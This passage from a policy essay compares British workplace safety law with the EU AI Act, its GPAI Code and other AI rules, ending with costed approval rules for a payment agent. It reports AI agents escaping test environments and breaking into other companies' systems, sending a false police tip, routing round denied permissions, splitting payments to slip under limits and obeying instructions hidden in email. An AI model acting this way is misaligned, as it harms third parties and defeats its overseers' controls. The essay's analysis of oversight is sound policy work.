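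New Zealand's change may not give owners the certainty they want. WorkSafe says in one place that small businesses must manage critical risks "ahead of other risks", which could mean they still have to deal with the others afterwards. An owner also has to decide which risks are critical, which is a smaller version of the hazard analysis that so many caterers could not do. The schedule of listed hazards should help most, because an owner can tick off what applies.

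The 20-worker threshold could also class a business as small while it had far more than 20 workers. A business counts as small if it has fewer than 20 workers for at least nine months of the financial year. An orchard with 12 permanent staff could therefore take on 60 pickers for a ten-week harvest and still count as small during the harvest, when it had the most people working on ladders.

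## How the first codes and laws for AI have worked so far

The European Union regulates the developers of general-purpose AI models much as Britain regulates employers, by setting broad duties in a statute and explaining them in a code of practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models hacked another company. In its first four months with that power, the Commission mostly asked companies questions. The same statute, the AI Act, also contains outright bans, which already apply, and duties for high-risk uses of AI, which the EU postponed before they took effect.

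### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to the developers, or "providers", of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must write technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most of these duties are easy to check. For example, a regulator can look for the summary on the company's website.

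Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI as examples. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

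Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. A developer that halves the chance of its model helping someone to attack a power station can't tell from the article whether it has done enough. British employers at least have the test of what is "reasonably practicable", which the courts have spent decades interpreting.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must define that level in advance, explain why it chose it, and hold back any model that exceeds it. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no public agency has to approve the rules. A developer only has to send its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties.

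### What a company gains by signing

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55. Until a harmonised standard is available, the Act allows providers to rely on the Code to show that they comply. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that follow one will be presumed to have met the duties it covers.

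The Code carries no such presumption, so signing it does not create a safe harbour like Victoria's, and the Commission can still decide that a signatory has broken the Act. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

A provider that does not sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. A British employer that departs from an approved code is in a similar position, because it also has to justify its alternative. But the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the law intentionally or negligently, while a British prosecutor does not have to prove intent or negligence.

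The main reward for signing is that it saves a company some work. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail. But a signature is only a promise, and the American experience with plants that policed their own pollution suggests that a regulator should not relax its scrutiny because a company has signed.

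### Writing the Code and deciding whether to sign it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They started in autumn 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May but three weeks before the duties began. The work took about nine months, slightly less than the fastest of the British texts, and the experts had little established practice in the technology to copy.

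Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to the experts' work. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, they complained that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for developers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this "was never the intention" of the deal they had struck. The final Code requires signatories to assess four named risks (chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

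Whether a developer must study its model's effect on elections is a political decision as much as a technical one. But the Code needed no vote in the European Parliament, so the people who had voted on the Act could only write a letter about that decision. The Robens committee justified bypassing the British Parliament on the grounds that it lacked time for details. That argument is weaker when the details include which dangers the law covers.

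Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI complained that the copyright provisions went too far and signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and said that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. If he was right, a signatory would be volunteering for duties that no legislature had imposed. But Article 55 of the Act is so broad that it is hard to say what goes beyond it. Its duty to reduce systemic risks could plausibly include almost any sensible safety measure, and no court has yet decided its limits.

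There is no good evidence yet on whether signing the Code makes a company safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed it, and all three later admitted that their models had got into other organisations' systems. A simple count of incidents would be unfair to them, because they build some of the most capable models and may have disclosed more than others.

### Deciding who is responsible for a risk

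Commitment 8 in the safety and security chapter shows how much a code can leave open. A signatory must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: someone must manage each risk (which the Code calls ownership), someone must help and check on that person (support and monitoring), someone independent must verify that the arrangements work (assurance), and the board or a similar body must supervise everyone (oversight). The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

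A developer with 5,000 employees might make its head of research the owner of the risk that a model helps hackers. A chief risk officer could monitor the head of research, internal auditors could provide assurance, and a board committee could oversee them all. A start-up with 30 employees has no internal auditors, and its head of research may also be a founder who sits on the board. It needs to know whether one person can both own a risk and oversee it, and whether it has to pay an outsider for assurance.

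On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret this one commitment. It concentrates on the measure that defines the four responsibilities, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It examines the ordinary meaning of the measure's words, then the surrounding text and related law, then its purpose. It also considers proportionality, the EU law principle that a burden should be no greater than its aim requires, and compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

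By then the Code was 15 months old, and the Commission had been able to enforce the underlying duties for almost three months. Signatories had already needed to allocate these responsibilities without the checklist. They now have Article 55, a commitment that explains part of the article, three measures that explain the commitment, and a study that explains the measures. Each text is more precise than the one before it but carries less legal weight, so a company could ignore the checklist without breaking the Act or the Code.

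Many companies will probably follow the list anyway, because showing the AI Office a completed checklist is safer than defending their own interpretation of "healthy risk culture". Black saw British financial firms treat guidance as rules in the same way. Start-ups may welcome this, since following a list costs less than hiring a lawyer. However, a company can also complete the checklist by appointing a chief risk officer whom nobody listens to, which is presumably why the Code requires companies to provide resources as well as appoint people.

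### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office has three main powers over providers. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

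The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would still be €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The maximum is proportionally harsher for small developers, although the Commission must keep any fine it imposes proportionate. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

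The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as a "first tool of choice". The Commission plans to use its formal powers when these dialogues are not sufficient. Anyone can look up HSE's notices in a public register, but the AI Office's dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer changed anything as a result.

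The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A few months earlier, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

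The AI Office has thirty-six evaluators and has so far sent requests to a few dozen companies, so it has roughly one evaluator per company. That is far more than Britain's councils have per workplace they inspect. Finding people who understand the newest models as well as the developers do is harder than finding enough people, because the companies can pay them much more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, contrasts them with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use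 after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had never published a summary of their training data.

Not every developer received the questions about safety, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and neither Meta nor the other developers Euractiv contacted replied immediately. It is therefore impossible to check whether the Commission is asking more of companies that refused to sign the Code. The requests were only a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

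The Commission toughened its language in September, after more incidents came to light. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

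The AI Office made its first requests about specific events in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents about their agents' break-ins, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

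By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a provider, ordered changes to a model or used its power to evaluate one. Four months is too short a time to call this a failure. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. British safety prosecutions can take much longer.

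In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell raise the more worrying criticism that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call for officials who can verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. Britain's financial regulator had the same weakness before 2008.

### How the regulator found out

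In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office and disclosed it publicly. This was how the law was supposed to work, since Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Other incidents took longer to reach the authorities. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made this public in September, and OpenAI never filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It also filed no report when its agents turned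 a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a health statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised to Australia for the delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives both cases as examples of companies deciding for themselves what to report and when.

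Part of the problem is how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent guesses a password and looks around another company's network for an hour without damaging anything, the developer may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to report, even though a regulator would very much want to know about the intrusion.

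Lawyers disagree even about the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

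The GPAI Code is more helpful than the Act on this point. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, and signatories promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. The experts who wrote the Code in effect filled a gap in the Act a year before the gap mattered. But only signatories have made that promise, and people can still disagree about which breaches are "serious".

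British safety law has an older solution to the same problem. Employers must report certain dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody was nearby. The regulations list them, so an employer doesn't have to decide how serious a near miss was. A similar list for AI might include any time a model left its test environment or entered a computer system without the owner's permission.

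### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The July incident raised a second legal problem because it happened during a test. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exclusion leaves the AI Office without authority over the escapes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes.

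The Commission says providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the Commission has the powers it needs. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less sure. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places a product on the market, and that there is no clear consensus about models not yet on the market.

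British safety law avoids this argument because section 3 of the 1974 Act covers how a business conducts itself. A factory that injures a passer-by while testing a new boiler has put someone outside the firm at risk, whether or not it ever sells the boiler. The EU's difficulty therefore comes from whom and what its duties cover, and precise rules for products on the market would have left the same gap.

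Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the Code. Both companies have promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. This could work, but oddly, a company that signed the Code could then face questions about its laboratory that a company that refused to sign might be able to resist.

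### Bans that apply and duties that wait

The AI Act also bans nine practices outright, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include scoring people on their social behaviour, building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, six months after the Act came into force. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU added it through the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025.

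These bans could start without a technical standard, but they did need some explanation. For example, the ban on recognising emotions at work does not cover physical states such as tiredness, so a haulage company may use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but a call centre may not use one to detect that an employee is bored. The Commission published guidelines with examples like these. It is still unclear how strictly national authorities will enforce the bans.

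The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or decide who can have a loan, mostly set goals. Companies must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. Harmonised standards were supposed to explain how to reach these goals. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025, but they were not ready in time.

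In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules until the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were in place. The adopted amendments set fixed dates instead. The rules for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

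A company could have tried to meet the goals without the standards, as British employers did when Parliament imposed the general duties in 1974, before most of the codes existed. It would have had no presumption of compliance and might have spent money on the wrong things. The EU, much more cautious than Britain, decided that a broad duty without detailed guidance was too uncertain to impose on business. As a result, people whose job applications an AI system rejects will wait longer for any of the protection.

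The experts finished the GPAI Code about ten weeks late, while the high-risk standards were so late by November 2025 that the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on them. This comparison of speed is rough and a little unfair, because the standards cover many more kinds of product and must be detailed enough that a company following them is legally presumed to comply. Still, if the duties on advanced models had also depended on finished standards, the AI Office might have had nothing to enforce in August 2026.

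Neither set of rules would do much to regulate the travel company's booking agent. Booking flights is not on the high-risk list, and the GPAI Code applies to the developer of the underlying model. The clearest duty is a transparency rule, which has applied since August 2026 and requires that customers know they are dealing with AI. The AI Office says it is monitoring the development of agents, and a recent European Commission call for tenders included help with evaluating their safety and security.

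### New South Wales, California and Singapore

In February 2026 New South Wales became the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of AI and digital work systems, according to the law firm Mallesons. Its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act imposes a binding general duty. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that software allocating work does not put workers' health and safety at risk, for example by setting unreasonable workloads or monitoring people excessively.

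Section 26A will apply to any code the state approves on the subject. However, the new duty is about workers, so the law would apply if the travel company's agent gave the company's staff more complaints than they could handle, but not if the agent wasted a customer's money.

California's SB 53, a binding statute that took effect in January 2026, combines management-based regulation with mandatory incident reporting. The largest developers of frontier models must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

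A 15-day deadline leaves less room for argument than a requirement to report without "undue delay". But the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which Fischer and Presta call narrow. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition. None of the escapes so far has clearly met it. Legislators who want the next escape to be reported would achieve more by widening the definition than by shortening the deadline.

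Singapore's government published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the other laws and codes here, it deals specifically with AI agents. It also has the least legal force, because it is voluntary and has no penalties of its own. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, make particular people accountable for it and require human approval at important points. A travel company could use that advice to decide when staff should approve a payment. If the company ignored the advice and a customer lost money, the customer would have to rely on Singapore's ordinary law.

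## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

British codes of practice have worked best where people already knew how to control a danger, an inspector could see whether they had done so, and it was clear who owed the duty. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others, and how well they meet them often differs between the company that develops an agent and the business that uses it.

Suppose a property management firm with 12 staff buys an agent to handle its payments. The agent reads the firm's email, passes rent on to landlords, returns tenants' deposits and pays plumbers, making about 5,000 payments a year. Nobody at the firm could have built it. The most obvious danger is a fraudulent email that seems to come from a landlord and gives new bank details. A clerk could be fooled too, but the agent might pay within seconds, and the money doesn't belong to the firm.

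### Whether there is good practice to write down

HSE can describe how to guard a press because engineers worked that out long ago. Similar agreement may be forming on how people should supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major platforms have independently moved beyond a choice to approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask the user to confirm an action or hand it back so the user can change the details.

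Developers document such controls for payments in fewer products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It found four browser agents that paused for approval at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Others may do so without their developers documenting it.

Monitoring is less settled. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that European standards bodies still had only drafts of the relevant standards in January 2026. The GPAI Code lists possible safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them online, but lets each developer decide which are appropriate.

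A regulator could write a useful code on approving payments now, but a detailed code on monitoring a model's reasoning would be mostly guesswork. A prescriptive rule on monitoring would require the same knowledge that is missing for the code, so a broad duty is the safer choice there.

### What an inspector could see

An agent can be easier to inspect than a press when its actions are recorded. The property firm's bank records show every payment, and if the firm also logs approvals, an inspector can check a whole year in an afternoon. A factory inspector mostly sees how people work on the day of the visit. This advantage depends on someone keeping the log. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, and 12 offered no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice that the user had reached a limit.

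An inspector who sees an agent make 1,000 correct rent payments learns little about how it will handle the first dishonest email it receives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation.

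Testing an agent alone can also mislead. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but the researchers chose the data so that no software could meet both targets. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

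The teams' software caught fewer sepsis cases. The share caught fell by about 59 percentage points with the most capable model, Mythos Preview, and by about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so the model's general ability would not have predicted this result. Much of the problem was that agents in teams checked the finished system less often and were more likely to ignore or excuse faults outside their own part of the job.

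Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. The 1974 Act similarly requires employers to have a written safety policy, and most of these policies name who is responsible for what. The conflict between the targets was artificial, so we can infer little about rent payments from the size of the gap. But a developer that sells a team of agents should test the team rather than a single agent.

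Inspection may also become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This strengthens the case for precise requirements on things outside the model, such as bank limits and logs, because an inspector can check them without understanding how the model reached a decision.

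### Who answers for the harm

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human ones, such as brokers and employees. Both may know things that the person they act for does not, go beyond their instructions or hand work to others. Human agents are usually controlled by rewarding, watching and punishing them. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software, which may act too fast for anyone to follow and has no money to pay a fine.

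Safety law places duties on people rather than on machines such as presses, and American law takes a similar approach to software. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of that law which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the property firm can't simply blame its AI agent.

Deciding who should be held responsible is harder. A payment to a fraudster might result from a weakness in the model, the platform's instructions, a faulty email tool or an employee who gave the agent too much access. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, and note that the companies behind an agent's tools often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. The problem also weakens incident reporting, because providers have to report a serious incident only where someone can establish a causal link to their system or model.

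HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses set up agents by filling in templates, and knowledge about these agents is divided between HubSpot and its customers. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use, while customers can't inspect the underlying model. Customers decide whether an action needs approval. Approval is required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

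Workplace law deals with divided control by giving suppliers and employers overlapping duties. This suits AI agents better than a rule aimed at one company, because that rule would miss faults elsewhere in the supply chain. The AI Act is weaker on this point. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight and explain how to carry it out, but barely requires the businesses using the systems to oversee them. Overlapping duties also need a record-keeping rule, because an investigator can examine a broken machine press after an accident but may find no trace of what a model did.

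### Whether the regulator has the skill

HSE's inspectors can learn about presses from colleagues who have examined hundreds of them. Few people have comparable experience with agents, and governments pay them poorly by the industry's standards. Gardhouse and colleagues put basic pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, offers $200,000 to $340,000. METR also has 30 staff working almost entirely on the risks of agents, while the 36 people who evaluate models for the EU have much broader duties.

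The shortage is a reason to set precise requirements for businesses like the property firm, because an inspector with ordinary training can compare payments with approvals. It helps less in choosing a law for developers, because an agency that can't judge a developer's safety case probably can't write a good rule about training models either.

### Three model families and thousands of users

A defect in a widely used AI model can reach thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas a defective factory press endangers only the people who work in that factory. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A regulator that persuades one of those companies to fix a fault can therefore protect far more people than an inspector who visits one office.

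The small businesses have little information of their own. Of the 30 agents, 25 came with no published results from internal safety tests. Platforms for building agents generally offered optional safeguards that customers had to set up themselves. Many small caterers waited for an inspector to tell them what hygiene law required, and the property firm may be just as passive about its agent's settings.

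A legislator could use this structure by requiring platforms to switch on payment approvals by default. The property firm would have some protection even if it never read the code of practice. A broad duty on the developer would still be useful for faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. But a developer can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions, so the law would also need to make the business partly responsible.

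### How fast agents change

Developers released or substantially updated 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 or 2025. In May 2026, AISI described how oversight might weaken, and by December it was reporting that some of the weakening had come faster than expected. New South Wales took about the same time, roughly seven months, to approve a safety code that others had already written.

Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months and a regulator revises its code every two years. Each edition of the code would have to last for eight models. Instructions for testing the first model might be useless by the third, which is a good reason to keep such details out of both codes and rules. A clause about checking new bank details could suit all eight, because invoice fraud long predates AI agents.

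### Three ways to require human approval

A legislator could write the requirement for the property firm in any of these forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | A business that uses an AI agent to make payments must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that a person approves any payment with a significant risk of loss. |
| Code clause | A named person who did not request the payment should approve it before the agent pays a new payee, uses changed bank details or pays more than £5,000. The request should show what has changed since the last payment and whether the bank could recover the money. |
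| Prescriptive rule | An AI agent must not pay more than £200 unless a person has approved the payment. |

As with the travel company's agent, an inspector could enforce the rule from the payment records alone, but would have to judge risk and cost to enforce the goal. Under the code, the inspector would check the approvals for new payees, changed details and large sums, and also ask to see a request and meet the person who approves requests.

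A logged approval may be weak evidence that an agent's action was appropriate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of users wrote standing policies on when an agent could act alone and when it had to ask. The agents still carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

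The request may also lack information a person needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. "Pay £900 to J. Morris" looks ordinary unless the request adds that J. Morris changed banks this morning. The code clause therefore specifies what the request should show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether an action can be undone.

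### When the developer replaces the model

The platform may move the property firm's agent to a newer model without the firm noticing, since some platforms, including HubSpot's, choose the model automatically. If the bank blocks every payment above £200 until a person approves it, the firm still complies with the rule after the change. It also still complies with the code clause, provided the bank's software picks out new payees and changed details.

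To meet the goal, the firm has to check whether its old arrangements are still good enough. If it had let the agent decide which payments were risky, it would need to retest that judgement with each new model. If each retest took 300 trial payments, as many tests as the warehouse needed for its sensors, four new models a year would mean 1,200 trials, a lot for an office of 12 people. The developer could run the trials once for all its customers, but they would not cover this firm's email and permissions.

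### How people and agents could game each version

A firm could most easily game the goal by writing a policy that classes almost every payment as low-risk. An inspector might disagree but would have to explain why. The firm might also let a second AI model approve payments and argue that no person could do better. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial products an automatic reviewer is often the only way to avoid constant prompts, and that users may have little control over it.

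Under the code, the firm could appoint an approver who clicks "yes" without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for low-quality approvals and ensuring that approvers do not benefit from the result. An inspector could check how long each approval took. Forty approvals in a minute would be hard to defend, although a firm aware of this check could tell its staff to wait ten seconds before clicking.

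The rule has the most obvious loophole, because the firm could divide a £900 rent payment into five payments of £180. The agent might do this without being told to. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. An employee may prop open a press guard to work faster, but the press does not bypass the guard on its own. A rule for agents therefore needs to cover linked payments, and a bank should enforce it outside the agent's control.

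### What the firm would spend

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4,000 of the firm's 5,000 payments are above £200, because most of them are rent, and that 500 fall under the code clause. Checking a routine payment takes two minutes, and an unusual one takes five because somebody may need to ring the landlord. Staff time costs £30 an hour. Reading the code or the rule costs the firm £20, while advice about what the goal requires costs £300. A good adviser tells the firm to check the same 500 payments as the code.

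| Version | Finding out what to do | Approvals a year | Staff time | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | £300 | 500 | £1,250 | £1,550 |
| Code clause | £20 | 500 | £1,250 | £1,270 |
| Prescriptive rule | £20 | 4,000 | £4,000 | £4,020 |

The rule produces the most approval requests, 16 a working day compared with two under the code, and may also protect people the least. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and warns that a person who has approved 300 harmless actions may approve a malicious one without properly checking it. At 16 requests a day, the approver would reach 300 in under four weeks. The warning comes from modelling, not from experiments with people, but it fits the evidence from users.

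Suppose fraudsters send ten fake changes of bank details in a year, eight of them involving more than £200. Under the code, the approver sees two requests a day, including all ten fakes, and might spot nine of them. Under the rule, the approver sees 16 requests a day, including only the eight fakes over £200, and might spot four because the workload is heavier.

Kaplow's comparison can show what this means across the economy. Imagine 50,000 similar firms. The £200 rule saves each one £280 in finding out what the law requires, but it adds £2,750 in staff time:

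£280 − £2,750 = −£2,470.

The rule loses money at every firm, but only because of the £200 threshold. If the legislator turned the code clause into a binding rule, the extra staff time would disappear and the saving would be

50,000 × £280 = £14 million a year.

Even if that rule cost £2 million more to write than the goal, it would recover the money in under eight weeks, so it would be worth having if it lasted only a year.

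Keeping the clause as a code would save slightly less. If 5 per cent of firms chose their own method and each paid £300 for advice, the other 47,500 would save a total of £13.3 million. The freedom to depart from the code would cost £700,000, or £280 for each of the 2,500 firms that used it. That freedom is worth keeping if their own methods are worth more than £280 a year to them on average. These figures exclude the cost of judging whether those methods are good enough. They also make the goal look better than it is, because some firms would neither pay for advice nor check anything.

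The result is different for a rule about testing the most advanced models. If ten developers each saved £50,000 a year, a rule that cost an extra £2 million to write would take four years to pay for itself. If each developer released a model every three months, it would have released 16 by then.

### Whether workplace law is the wrong comparison

A critic could reject the whole comparison because factory presses don't pursue goals. In 2026 Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) cites these incidents in arguing that AI nobody can scrutinise undermines accountability. A control that works on a passive machine may fail on software that can look for ways round it. Lawmakers have also learned a great deal from workplace accidents, each of which usually harmed people at one site. A serious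 fault in a widely used model could cause harm in thousands of places before anyone learned from the first case.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that safety law has always had to control people as well as machines. Workers remove guards, hide mistakes and invent shortcuts, so employers have to supervise them, limit their access and arrange the work so that one person's error doesn't kill anyone. The law can also require action before an accident happens, as it does with the offshore safety case.

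This reply is convincing for the property firm. Its bank can refuse an unapproved payment whatever the agent tries, so the firm doesn't need to understand how the agent works. The reply is less convincing for the developer of a new model, who may have no equally simple barrier and may be unable to tell whether good behaviour in a test will continue after release. The closest workplace comparison is an oil platform or a nuclear plant, though engineers there can usually explain how the equipment works.
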